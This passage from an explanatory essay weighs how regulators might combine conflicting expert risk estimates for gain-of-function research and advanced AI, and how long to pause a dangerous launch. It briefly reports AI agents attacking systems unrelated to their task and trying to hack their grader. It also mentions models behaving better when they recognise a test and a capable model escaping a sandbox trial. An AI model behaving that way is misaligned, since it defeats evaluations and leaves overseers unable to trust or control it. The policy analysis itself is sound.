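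The government then commissioned a study of the risks and benefits from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which chose to report mainly relative risks. It compared an accident involving an altered virus with the same accident involving an unaltered one. If a is the accident rate, s the chance that an infection spreads and d the number of deaths, the ratio is

(a × s₁ × d₁)/(a × s₀ × d₀) = (s₁ × d₁)/(s₀ × d₀).

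The accident rate cancels out of the ratio, so the analysts could avoid one of the most disputed inputs. The ratio is useful for ranking experiments, but not for judging whether any of them is safe enough. A tenfold increase matters enormously if the unaltered virus has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a pandemic, but hardly at all if the chance is one in a billion.

The study also contained enough information for an absolute estimate. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites it for an estimate that all such research in the United States has a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance each year of causing an accidental pandemic. This is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, even though theirs was for a single laboratory, but far higher than Fouchier's. The government had no risk limit to compare these estimates with.

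The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a review framework. A panel would weigh the risks and benefits of each proposal that a funding agency referred to it, again without a numerical limit. The magazine Reason (2025) reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged.

In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and asked for a new policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed on 20 July. It bars federal funding for any experiment with a substantial risk of one of seven results, such as a more transmissible pathogen, if that result could seriously harm society. An independent body will review borderline proposals to confirm that they fall outside the ban. The 2025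 suspension continues until that body exists and the funding agencies have issued their guidance, for which the policy set deadlines in October and November 2026. The suspension covers 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

The policy replaces a list of pathogens with what it calls a risk-based approach, but its test is still stated in words rather than numbers. For a borderline proposal, experts have to judge whether the experiment has a "non-trivial likelihood" of making a pathogen more dangerous, or whether that result is "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The chance that the pathogen then escapes, which was the subject of the dispute, has little bearing on the decision, and a researcher cannot avoid the ban by installing better safety cabinets. Officials therefore do not have to choose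 between two estimates that differ by a factor of 40 million, but the policy treats careful and careless laboratories alike. Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, warned that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice.

### Averaging the estimates

A regulator who does want to use the experts' estimates needs a way to combine them. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, another at 20 percent, and the law forbids anything above 5 percent. The plain average is about 10 percent, so the regulator should refuse permission.

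The regulator could average the odds instead. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), which makes the two experts' odds about 0.001 and 0.25. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is

√(0.001 × 0.25) ≈ 0.016,

or a probability of about 1.6 percent. The regulator should now give permission, although the experts and the limit are the same as before.

The plain average and the geometric mean suit different kinds of disagreement. The plain average is right if one expert understands the technology, the other does not, and the regulator has no idea which is which, because the risk is then equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.1 percent. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts understand the technology but have misjudged the evidence somewhat, one estimating too high and the other too low, since errors of this kind tend to multiply the odds rather than add to them.

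Each method has a weakness that a determined expert could exploit. The plain average barely depends on how low the lower estimate is. If the first expert said 0.0001 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the average would stay at 10 percent, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.05 percent. An expert who said zero would bring the geometric mean to zero, whatever the other expert said. In the virus dispute, the plain average of the two upper estimates is 0.05 percent per laboratory-year, half of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure. The geometric mean is about one in 6 million, mostly because of three factors nobody had measured.

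The regulator may also trust one expert more than the other. If the regulator takes a weighted average of the two probabilities, the combined estimate exceeds 5 percent when the worried expert gets at least a quarter of the weight. If the regulator combines the odds instead, the worried expert needs 72 percent of the weight.

The plain average seems the safer default for disputes this wide. Experts who differ by a factor of 200 usually disagree about how the world works, and a regulator who thinks the worried expert has an even chance of being right can't honestly put the risk at 1.6 percent.

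### Planning for the worst credible estimate

When the stakes are this high, some people would use the highest credible estimate, 20 percent, instead of an average, and refuse permission. This rule is hard to apply because the regulator must decide which experts are credible. Consulting more experts can raise the highest estimate but never lower it, so a regulator that consulted enough of them would refuse almost anything.

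The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that worst-case rules are foolish in ordinary life, since anyone who strictly followed one would never cross a road. He accepts them only when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, one option's worst outcome is far worse than the other's, and avoiding that outcome does not mean giving up too much. A ban on a few flu experiments may well meet the last condition, especially if other research can provide similar benefits, but a permanent ban on a technology that could cure many diseases does not, because it gives up too much.

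A worst-case rule gets more support from an argument that the economist Martin Weitzman made about climate change in 2009. Suppose that a loss of 1 unit has a probability of 1/2, a loss of 2 units has a probability of 1/4, a loss of 4 units has a probability of 1/8, and so on. The expected loss is

1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/8 + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …,

which grows without limit, even though there is an even chance of losing just 1 unit. If the probabilities shrank by a factor of four at each step instead of two, the expected loss would be finite. Weitzman showed that when people have little data about a system, they can't rule out the first pattern, because extreme events are too rare to reveal how fast their probabilities shrink. The result of a cost-benefit analysis may then depend almost entirely on what the analyst assumes about the most extreme outcomes.

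Critics, including the economist William Nordhaus, replied that the infinite result depends on special assumptions and that real losses have a ceiling. Weitzman agreed about the ceiling but said the result then depends on where the analyst sets it. For human extinction, the ceiling could be eight billion lives, or Kent's 10¹⁷ if future people count in full. The argument counts against the geometric mean, which can give almost no weight to an expert's warning about extreme losses, but it gives no reason to treat 20 percent as the true probability.

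### Making the developer prove safety

The regulator could also refuse permission until the developer shows that the risk is below 5 percent. This is a strong form of the precautionary principle. The weaker form in the Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong form puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about the technology and has most to gain from it. The 2026 policy on pathogens partly does this. Researchers must certify in writing whether their work could fall under the ban, and they can lose federal funding for up to five years if they make a false statement.

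Even when developers bear the burden of proof, someone still has to judge their estimates. Fouchier's calculation was a developer's proof of safety, and it put the risk far below any limit a regulator might set. Such a rule therefore needs standards of evidence as well as a limit. For example, a regulator could refuse to count any precaution that nobody has measured. Without the three large factors, Fouchier's estimate for the Rotterdam laboratory rises from about one in 33 billion a year to about one in 330,000, which is still at least 30 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Lipsitch and Inglesby also wanted the assessment to be directed by people with no stake in the result. Fouchier worked in the field and disclosed this.

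### Choosing what does tolerably well either way

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units and a ban would give up 5 units of benefits. A 5 percent limit could come from these figures, since a 5 percent chance of losing 100 units is an expected loss of 5 units. Suppose the regulator also has a third option, safeguards that cost 1 unit and remove three-quarters of the risk. The table shows the expected loss from each option under each expert's estimate. It also shows each option's largest regret, which is the most the regulator could lose compared with the best choice for whichever estimate is correct.

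| Option | Loss if the risk is 0.1% | Loss if the risk is 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0.1 | 20 | 15 |
| Go ahead with safeguards | 1.0 | 6 | 1 |
| Ban | 5 | 5 | 4.9 |

A worst-case rule still selects the ban, because the ban loses at most 5 units. But safeguards are not much worse than the best option, whichever expert is right. They also have the lowest expected loss under both the plain average and the geometric mean, so the choice between them no longer matters.

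This works only if the safeguards remove enough of the risk. If they removed a quarter of it, they would lose 16 units at the higher estimate, and the ban would have the smallest regret. People who recommend a compromise should therefore have to show how much risk it removes, which may be as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

### When precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle is that there are risks on every side. A rule that stops an activity until somebody proves it safe should also require proof that stopping it is safe. A ban on dangerous research could in principle cause the pandemic that it was meant to prevent. The American Society for Microbiology made a similar complaint about the 2026 policy, saying that the ban would impede the country's response to future outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function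 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports.

One reply is to restrict the principle to catastrophes and compare the worst outcomes on each side, which is roughly what Sunstein recommends. In the table, the loss is 5 units from a ban and 100 from a catastrophe, so the principle does not forbid both options. Another reply is to look for a safer way to get the same benefit. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that the money for altering viruses could pay for other flu research, surveillance or treatments, most of which carry little or no risk of a pandemic. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, Lipsitch and colleagues based part of their case on the Nuremberg Code, which permits risky research on human subjects only if no safer method would provide the same benefit.

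These replies fail when both options could end in catastrophe and neither has a safer substitute. The regulator then has to go back to using the probabilities, however unreliable they are.

### When tiny probabilities decide everything

A different problem with rules that multiply probabilities by losses is that anyone could stop any project by describing a large enough disaster. Suppose somebody claims that a new kind of paint could lead to human extinction, and a regulator puts the chance at one in a trillion. With 10¹⁷ future lives at stake, the expected loss is 100,000 lives, more than any benefit of the paint could justify.

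If a regulator ignores every probability below some cut-off, such as one in a billion, the cut-off has to apply to the whole programme. Otherwise a developer could divide a dangerous project into a thousand small ones, each just below it. A better reply to a far-fetched claim that a paint might lead to extinction is that banning the paint might also do so. Without evidence for one possibility over the other, the two roughly cancel. Such risks don't cancel when physicists can describe a specific way in which a collider might destroy the Earth, or when laboratories have a record of accidents.

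The objection also applies only if the probability is tiny. At the upper end of Fouchier's range, even a pandemic that killed 1.4 billion people would mean an expected 0.04 deaths per laboratory-year, which is too few to justify stopping the work. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, the danger outweighs the other considerations, but a chance of one in 1,000 each year is not tiny, and people buy insurance against risks of that size.

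### Estimates of 0.12 and 50 percent

For AI the estimates are closer together than in the virus dispute, and none of the prominent ones is tiny. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project gave 0.12 percent, and Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives about 50 percent, though their definitions differ somewhat. The plain average of the two is 25 percent and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.4 percent, so a regulator with a 5 percent limit should again refuse permission under the first method and grant it under the second. The geometric mean is sensitive to small changes here. If the superforecasters' 0.38 percent replaces the sceptics' 0.12 percent, it rises to 5.8 percent, so the regulator should refuse permission under both methods.

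Irving does not claim that the 50 percent is precise. It reflects several basic disputes about AI that Irving does not expect anyone to settle before it is too late to change course. This is a good reason to avoid a confident number, but it doesn't lead to 50 percent in particular, because the overall risk also depends on how the disputes combine. Suppose there are three independent disputes, each with an even chance of turning out badly. The risk that everyone dies is 12.5 percent if all three have to turn out badly, and 87.5 percent if any one of them is enough.

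A regulator doesn't have to accept Irving's estimate to act on it. In a weighted arithmetic average, the risk exceeds 5 percent once Irving's estimate gets about a tenth of the weight and the sceptics' estimates get the rest. It would be hard to justify giving less weight than that to someone who has worked on AI safety for almost a decade, at OpenAI, DeepMind and a government institute. The sceptics might persuade a regulator that the risk is probably small, but they would need extremely strong arguments to show that Irving has less than a one in ten chance of being right.

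The higher estimate also makes a compromise harder to justify. With the costs in the table and estimates of 0.12 and 50 percent, safeguards that remove three-quarters of the risk have a larger maximum regret than a ban, and they would have to remove at least 82 percent to be the better choice. These costs are invented, and a permanent ban on advanced AI could cost far more than 5 units if it prevented major medical advances. Irving asks for a pause, which would cost less than a permanent ban if it ended. Sunstein's conditions likewise favour measures with low costs relative to the possible loss, such as reporting rules, over a permanent ban.

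An AI developer who has to prove that its system is safe could easily repeat Fouchier's mistake. Suppose a company claims that its training prevents 90 percent of dangerous behaviour, that monitoring catches 99 percent of the rest, and that staff can shut the system down in time in 99 percent of the cases they catch. Multiplying the three failure rates would give a 100,000-fold reduction in risk. But the company's own figures support a reduction of only about 500-fold, because staff can't respond to the 1 percent of cases that monitoring misses. The reduction would be smaller if the behaviour that survives training is the kind that monitoring is worst at detecting.

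## How long to wait when safety improves with time

A regulator who decides that a technology is too dangerous to launch today may still want to launch it later, once engineers have made it safer. But people go on dying of other causes while the regulator waits. The best time to launch depends on how quickly the technology is becoming safer and how dangerous the world is without it.

### The basic rule

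Let P₀ be the chance that launching the technology today would kill everyone. Safety research lowers this chance at a rate r, so after t years it is P₀e^(−rt). Let m be the background hazard per year. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is then

e^(−mt) × (1 − P₀e^(−rt)).

If the risk at launch is currently P, waiting another year lowers it by about rP. The price is about m(1 − P), the chance of dying that year when a launch would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile as long as rP is larger than m(1 − P), so the best time to launch is when the two are equal, which happens when

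P = m/(m + r).

If the risk is already below this level, there is no reason to wait.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls at a rate of 10 percent a year, halving about every seven years. A person with 40 years left to live has an average hazard of death of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. If m is that hazard, the launch should wait until the risk falls to 0.025/0.125, or 20 percent, which takes about nine years. If m is instead a 0.1 percent yearly chance that humanity dies out from other causes, the launch should wait until the risk is about 1 percent, which takes about 39 years.

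| Launch | Risk at launch | A person's chance of living to see a success | Humanity's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 9 years | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| After 39 years | 1% | 37% | 95% |

Choosing m is a moral decision. Setting it to ordinary mortality means trying to maximize how many people alive today survive the launch. If m is instead the chance of extinction, only humanity's survival matters, and deaths during the wait don't count as long as other people take the place of those who die. Waiting 39 years instead of nine greatly improves humanity's chance of survival, but most people alive today would die before the launch.

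Damon Binder published the extinction version in 2021, and Bostrom cites it as a minimalist model of the same problem. Binder also pointed out that anyone who cares mainly about their own survival will accept more risk than is best for humanity. For example, a government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch once the risk fell to about 9 percent, instead of waiting for it to reach 1 percent.

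According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is large compared with that from all other existential threats combined. How long to wait also depends on how fast safety improves, since a high risk is no reason to wait if research can't lower it.

If r is zero, the formula gives the strange result P = 1, which means launching at once however dangerous the technology is. A constant background hazard will eventually kill everyone, so even a tiny chance of a successful launch is better than none. Few people would accept this result, because it comes from giving no value to the years before the launch.

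### How long people would wait in Bostrom's model

Bostrom's model counts those years. With m₀ and m₁ again as the yearly hazards of death before and after a successful launch, a person can expect to live for

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. The first part of the formula covers the years before the launch and the second part the years after it. The best time to launch is now when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). With Bostrom's figures of 2.5 percent for m₀ and 0.07 percent for m₁, this is nearly the same as the simple rule, except when the launch is almost certain to fail.

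The table shows the best delay for several starting risks. The last column repeats the 50 percent case with each future year worth 3 percent less than the year before.

| Risk removed each year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 50% risk, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 29 years |
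| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If research removes 90 percent of the remaining risk each year, little danger is left after two years. At 1 percent a year, a nine-year wait lowers a 50 percent risk only to about 46 percent, while a fifth of the people in the model die. The simple rule never gives a wait of more than about 9.3 years at a starting risk of 50 percent and ordinary mortality, whatever the rate of progress.

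However, the argument about slow progress depends heavily on the background hazard, m. With m at 0.1 percent and progress at 1 percent a year, the best wait is about 170 years. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival should therefore be much more patient with slow research.

Discounting usually lengthens the wait, because it removes most of the value of the later centuries that a launch could bring. But it can shorten the wait if life after the launch is much better, because impatient people want the improvement sooner. If each year after a success is worth twice as much as a year now, Bostrom's formulas give a wait of 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with it, for a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year.

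Bostrom also tried a version in which people dislike gambling with their remaining years. They wait somewhat longer, but in the same case they still launch at a risk of 21 percent.

The model overstates the harm of waiting because it assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year. The actual figure is about 0.8 percent of the world's population, or 62 million people. A constant hazard of 2.5 percent gives the right average life expectancy, but many people in the model die decades too early. If m is 0.8 percent, the simple rule is to launch after 19 years, at about 7 percent risk, instead of after nine years, at 20 percent. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the best wait for them is between nine and 19 years.

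### Who would want to wait?

Old and young people would also disagree about when to launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls at a rate of 10 percent a year, someone with ten years left to live should want a launch today, while a child with 70 years left should want to wait about 14 years, until the risk is 12.5 percent. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain from a launch. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would tend to shorten the wait.

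Bostrom rejects one view that would lengthen the wait, which is that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years. If so, the old would gain little from a launch and the young could lose a great deal. He argues that illness and loneliness are much of what makes extra years unattractive in old age, and that a successful launch might cure the illness. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

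Better ordinary medicine would also lengthen the wait. If it cut m from 2.5 to 0.25 percent, the wait in the main example would rise from nine years to 30. A dangerous period would shorten the wait, for instance if less advanced AI made biological weapons easier to produce.

### When nobody knows how fast safety is improving

All these results depend on r, which nobody has measured for AI. If the starting risk is 50 percent and m is 2.5 percent, the best choice is to launch now when r is 2 percent, but to wait seven and a half years when r is 20 percent. It would be a mistake to choose a launch date today and keep to it whatever researchers discover.

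Bostrom therefore modelled a developer who tests the system repeatedly and decides after each result whether to launch. The chance of failing a test equals the system's true risk, so a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Even these weak tests help. Across eight scenarios, they changed the average wait by up to about two years in either direction and lowered the average risk at launch by up to 3.6 percentage points, though in two scenarios that risk rose slightly because good results allowed an earlier launch.

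This works only if developers act on bad results and AI models don't behave better when they recognise a test.

### Where in development a pause helps most

So far we have assumed that a year of safety research is equally productive whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn much faster once they have the finished system, because they can examine it directly and use it to help with the work. He calls this a "safety windfall". Researchers would solve the easiest problems first, and then progress would slow down.

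In one of his scenarios, the system will be ready in five years, and until then research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year. Once the system is ready, the rate rises to 70 percent a year for about four months, then drops to 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent from then on. At these rates, the five years of work before the system exists remove 23 percent of the risk, and the first four months or so with the finished system remove 30 percent of what is left.

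Suppose launching today would carry a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, and the risk falls to 39 percent by the time the system is ready in five years. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years, until fast safety progress ends, and lowers the risk to 20 percent. If developers could instead build the system immediately, they should do so and still pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch at 26 percent risk instead of 20, but five years sooner.

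Although the case for pausing late depends on the windfall, the reason to hurry beforehand is ordinary mortality. With m at 0.1 percent, saving five years would not be worth an extra 6 percentage points of risk. So someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival could accept all of Bostrom's assumptions about research and still see no reason to hurry.

A more serious difficulty is that all the danger from the AI in Bostrom's main models comes at launch. In those models, researchers can study a finished superintelligence indefinitely without the AI itself causing a catastrophe. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but the agents were apparently still under evaluation. A much more capable system might do harm before anyone decided to launch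 it.

Gan's model includes danger during development, and in it early pauses reduce risk more than late ones. The model has 18 months between automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts. A 12-month pause at the start of that period cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15 percent if developers put the freed computing power into safety research and then resume at their original pace. From about month 16, starting a pause raises the risk, because the existing AI is already dangerous and there is little later danger left for new research to reduce.

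Gan also tested assumptions closer to Bostrom's. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time to pause is around month nine. The chance of catastrophe is then 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. That three-point reduction is small given how quickly a regulator could miss the right moment. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) uses the same path of development, in which AI takes about 15 months to cover the first half and only three months to cover the second. A regulator who planned to stop at the halfway point but reacted three months late would act only after development was complete.

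These figures are assumptions, and an "early" pause in Gan's model still begins when AI can already automate coding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping sooner. The agreement would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development could continue without catastrophic risk, while people kept using current AI. People would lose less by waiting, since current systems could still help with medicine and other research. But the proposal depends on safety research progressing without more capable systems to study.

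Amodei argues that this was impossible in 2023, when others first proposed a pause, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people significantly. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In the timing rule, this means that r was close to zero in 2023 and is much higher now.

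Amodei's argument seems good for experiments on AI models, but it doesn't show that a pause in 2023 would have been useless. He also wants more time for the public to decide how to use AI, and governments could have started on that while models were weaker. He also heads a company that would have had to pause. His argument doesn't help decide when to pause, because next year's models will probably be even more informative than this year's. Bostrom, however, warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause later when it would help.

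The AI Futures Project's international plan, which Gan outlines, tries to find a middle point. The United States and China would pause development in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. These AIs would then work on safety. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes developers first training the AIs to be honest and having them monitor each other, then using vast numbers of them for alignment research. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, so he would presumably expect less from a short pause than Bostrom does.

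The plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Bostrom sees a danger in open-ended pauses. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they and their successors will always have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades.

### Computing power that builds up during a pause

Unless a pause also covers chips and data centres, companies will keep building them. When the pause ended, developers could train much larger systems and might quickly make up the lost time. This unused capacity is usually called a compute overhang.

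In Gan's equations, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After a 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month period, research would resume at twice its original speed, and developers would need about 11 months to finish instead of 18. The pause would therefore delay the final system by only about five months.

After a five-year pause, developers would have about 1,000 times as much computing power and could finish in roughly one month. If computing power had doubled only once a year, they would need about five months.

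Faster progress after a pause can reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because developers later spend less time in the stages when AI is dangerous. The model assumes that making an advance quickly does not make it more dangerous. If faster progress leads to mistakes or gives society less time to adapt, it could cancel the benefit of the pause. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project has warned of a very fast takeoff after an international agreement ends.

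There is little direct evidence on how large the effect would be. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for cases in which a technology caught up rapidly after a halt, and concluded that they are uncommon. Land speed records were a partial exception, though the jump did not last, and the US navy between the world wars may have been another. This finding is mildly reassuring, but warships and racing cars are poor guides to a technology whose main input can quadruple in a year.

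Computing power might not keep growing that fast during a pause. Companies would have less reason to buy chips if they could not train better models, although they would still need chips to serve customers. The effect would take time, because a very large data centre takes about two to five years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Much of the computing power added during a one-year pause would come from data centres already under construction when it began, but during a five-year pause investors could cancel many later projects.

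Algorithms could also improve during a pause. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that each year's improvements in algorithms have the same effect as multiplying computing power by about 3.5. If that continued during a one-year pause while computing power quadrupled, developers would resume with the equivalent of 14 times as much computing power. A strict pause would probably slow this progress, since researchers need experiments to find better algorithms. In the paper's model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. A pause that limited new hardware as well as training should therefore be followed by a smaller jump in capabilities.

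*The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, from September 2026, still lists the danger of stockpiled computing power as an open question. The danger depends partly on how developers use that power. In Gan's model, a laboratory that resumed after a year could follow its original schedule with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half. It could use the rest for safety research, as long as someone prevented it from going faster.

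## Acting before the danger can be measured

To decide how long to wait, a regulator needs to know roughly how dangerous a technology is and how quickly it is becoming safer. Nobody knows either early on, and by the time the harms are clear, people may depend on the technology so heavily that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is called Collingridge's dilemma, after the British academic David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

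Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, when a ban would have inconvenienced few people. Some doctors objected at the time, but researchers had no strong evidence until the 1970s that even low levels of lead harm children. By then manufacturers had designed refineries and car engines around leaded petrol, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that secondary schools might similarly be unable to give up AI chatbots, even after learning that pupils do worse with them.

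Collingridge's advice was to favour decisions that are easy to correct later. Economists had already found a way to put a value on this.

### What it is worth to be able to stop

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that it can be right to postpone an irreversible project, such as building on wild land, even when its expected value is positive. Going ahead gives up the chance to act on anything people learn later, and the value of that chance is called option value.

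Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance of being safe, which would be worth 1 unit, and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs 5 units. Going ahead now is worth

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4.

Suppose also that waiting reduces the value of everything that follows by a fifth. If the technology is dangerous, there is a probability q that the regulator discovers this during the wait and cancels the project. Waiting is then worth

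0.8 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 5) = 0.32 + 0.4q,

which is more than 0.4 when q is above 0.2. An even chance of discovering the danger makes waiting worth 0.52, although going ahead now was already a good bet.

The 0.2 threshold for q assumes that waiting reduces the harm from a disaster along with the benefits, and that there are no false alarms. If waiting reduces only the benefits, q has to be above 0.36 for waiting to be worthwhile. If false alarms are possible and q is 0.5, waiting stops being worthwhile when there is more than a one in six chance that the regulator would wrongly cancel a safe technology.

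The case for waiting depends on the launch being irreversible. If the regulator could launch the technology now and recall it as soon as a danger was discovered, before it did any harm, launching would be worth 0.4 + 0.5q, which is always more than waiting.

The regulator still needs a catastrophe estimate, as the table shows for the same costs and benefits.

| Chance of disaster | Value of going ahead now | Waiting is better if q is above |
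|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | Never better |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 15% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 50% | −2 | Do not go ahead now, whatever q is |

With these stakes, the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project, who put the risk from AI at 0.12 percent, should not wait even for a perfect test. A regulator who accepts Irving's 50 percent should refuse even if waiting would reveal nothing. Option value matters most for people with estimates in between, but it can matter to sceptics too if the disaster is bad enough. With a loss of 500 units instead of 5, a 0.12 percent risk would justify waiting whenever q is above about 0.17.

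### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The size of q depends on how people learn about the danger. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, which happens as time passes, from learning by doing, which happens as people develop or use more of the technology. With a new drug, treating 10,000 patients instead of 100 reveals rare side effects, but researchers have to wait to detect a cancer that takes ten years to develop. Waiting for evidence delays the benefits, but developing or using more of the technology to get that evidence risks the harm.

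During a complete pause, researchers can learn only by waiting. Amodei claims that a pause in 2023 would have taught them little, which implies that q was close to zero then. Irving expects the answers to the most important questions about AI to come too late, which would also make q small for a short pause. But with a risk estimate of 50 percent, Irving doesn't need option value to justify one.

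A regulator may be able to learn about a technology's risks by trying it on a small scale. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether to allow an algorithm's immediate release or require a trial in a sandbox, a restricted setting. After a trial, the regulator would release the algorithm or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each believes. The proposal suits harms that a trial can reveal and contain, but it suits AI takeover less well because a model may recognise that it is in a trial, and a very capable one might escape.

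### Adopting a technology gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a promising technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology proves harmful, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back.

As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10 percent a year. After ten years without a disaster, their estimate should fall to about 4 percent, and after 20 years to about 1.5 percent. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology first in the sectors where misuse would do the least damage, and add the others as confidence grows. Under fairly weak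 conditions, adoption should start slowly and then accelerate.

Less obviously, Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster can deserve slower adoption. Take a sector that produces 1 unit a year with the old technology and 1.2 with the new one. If the disaster comes and the sector is stuck, damage of 1.5 units a year turns its output into a net loss of 0.3. Suppose the chance of being stuck is one half. The chance each year that a disaster both happens and traps the sector is then

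0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005.

With a discount rate of 6 percent, the old technology's output, growing at 1 percent a year, has a present value of 1/(0.06 − 0.01), or 20. If the new technology improves by 3 percent a year, the net loss grows at the same rate and has a present cost of 0.3/(0.06 − 0.03), or 10. The expected loss from switching is 0.005 × (20 + 10), or 0.15 a year. This is less than the gain of 0.2, so the sector should switch. If the new technology instead improves by 5 percent a year, the net loss has a present cost of 30, and the expected loss rises to 0.005 × (20 + 30), or 0.25 a year. This is more than the gain, so the sector should wait.

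Faster improvement also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. But the result holds only if the damage grows in step with the technology's abilities. If the damage had an upper limit, faster improvement would more often be a reason to hurry.

In this model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly when they bear only part of the harm. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If such taxes are impractical, a regulator can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

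The model fits misuse in particular industries better than it fits extinction. It assumes that people can learn about the danger only by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. The model also counts every year without a disaster as equally good evidence. But ten such years with weak AI systems would be little evidence about a much stronger one, because the step hazard comes with the stronger system.

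### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model includes both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, which it can never scale back down. The technology is either good or bad. Like society, the firm likes good technology and dislikes bad technology, but it may ignore some of the harm or receive an outsized share of the gains. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, who can impose taxes or limits.

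Under what Koh and Sanguanmoo call an adaptive speed limit, the regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it controlled development and had only its own information. It sets that path as a cap, lets the firm choose any level below it without penalty, and revises the cap as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other tax or limit offers a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm might know and however much it prefers risk. Society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator had run the development itself.

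The earlier numbers help explain why. Suppose the firm counts only a fifth of the harm, and so sees a disaster as a loss of 1 unit instead of 5. In a one-off decision, society should refuse if the chance of disaster is above 17 percent, but the firm will go ahead unless it believes the chance is above 50 percent. If the firm stays below the cap, it must have seen very bad news, and society gains even more from its caution than the firm does. A tax or subsidy that pushed the firm to use its whole allowance would waste that information.

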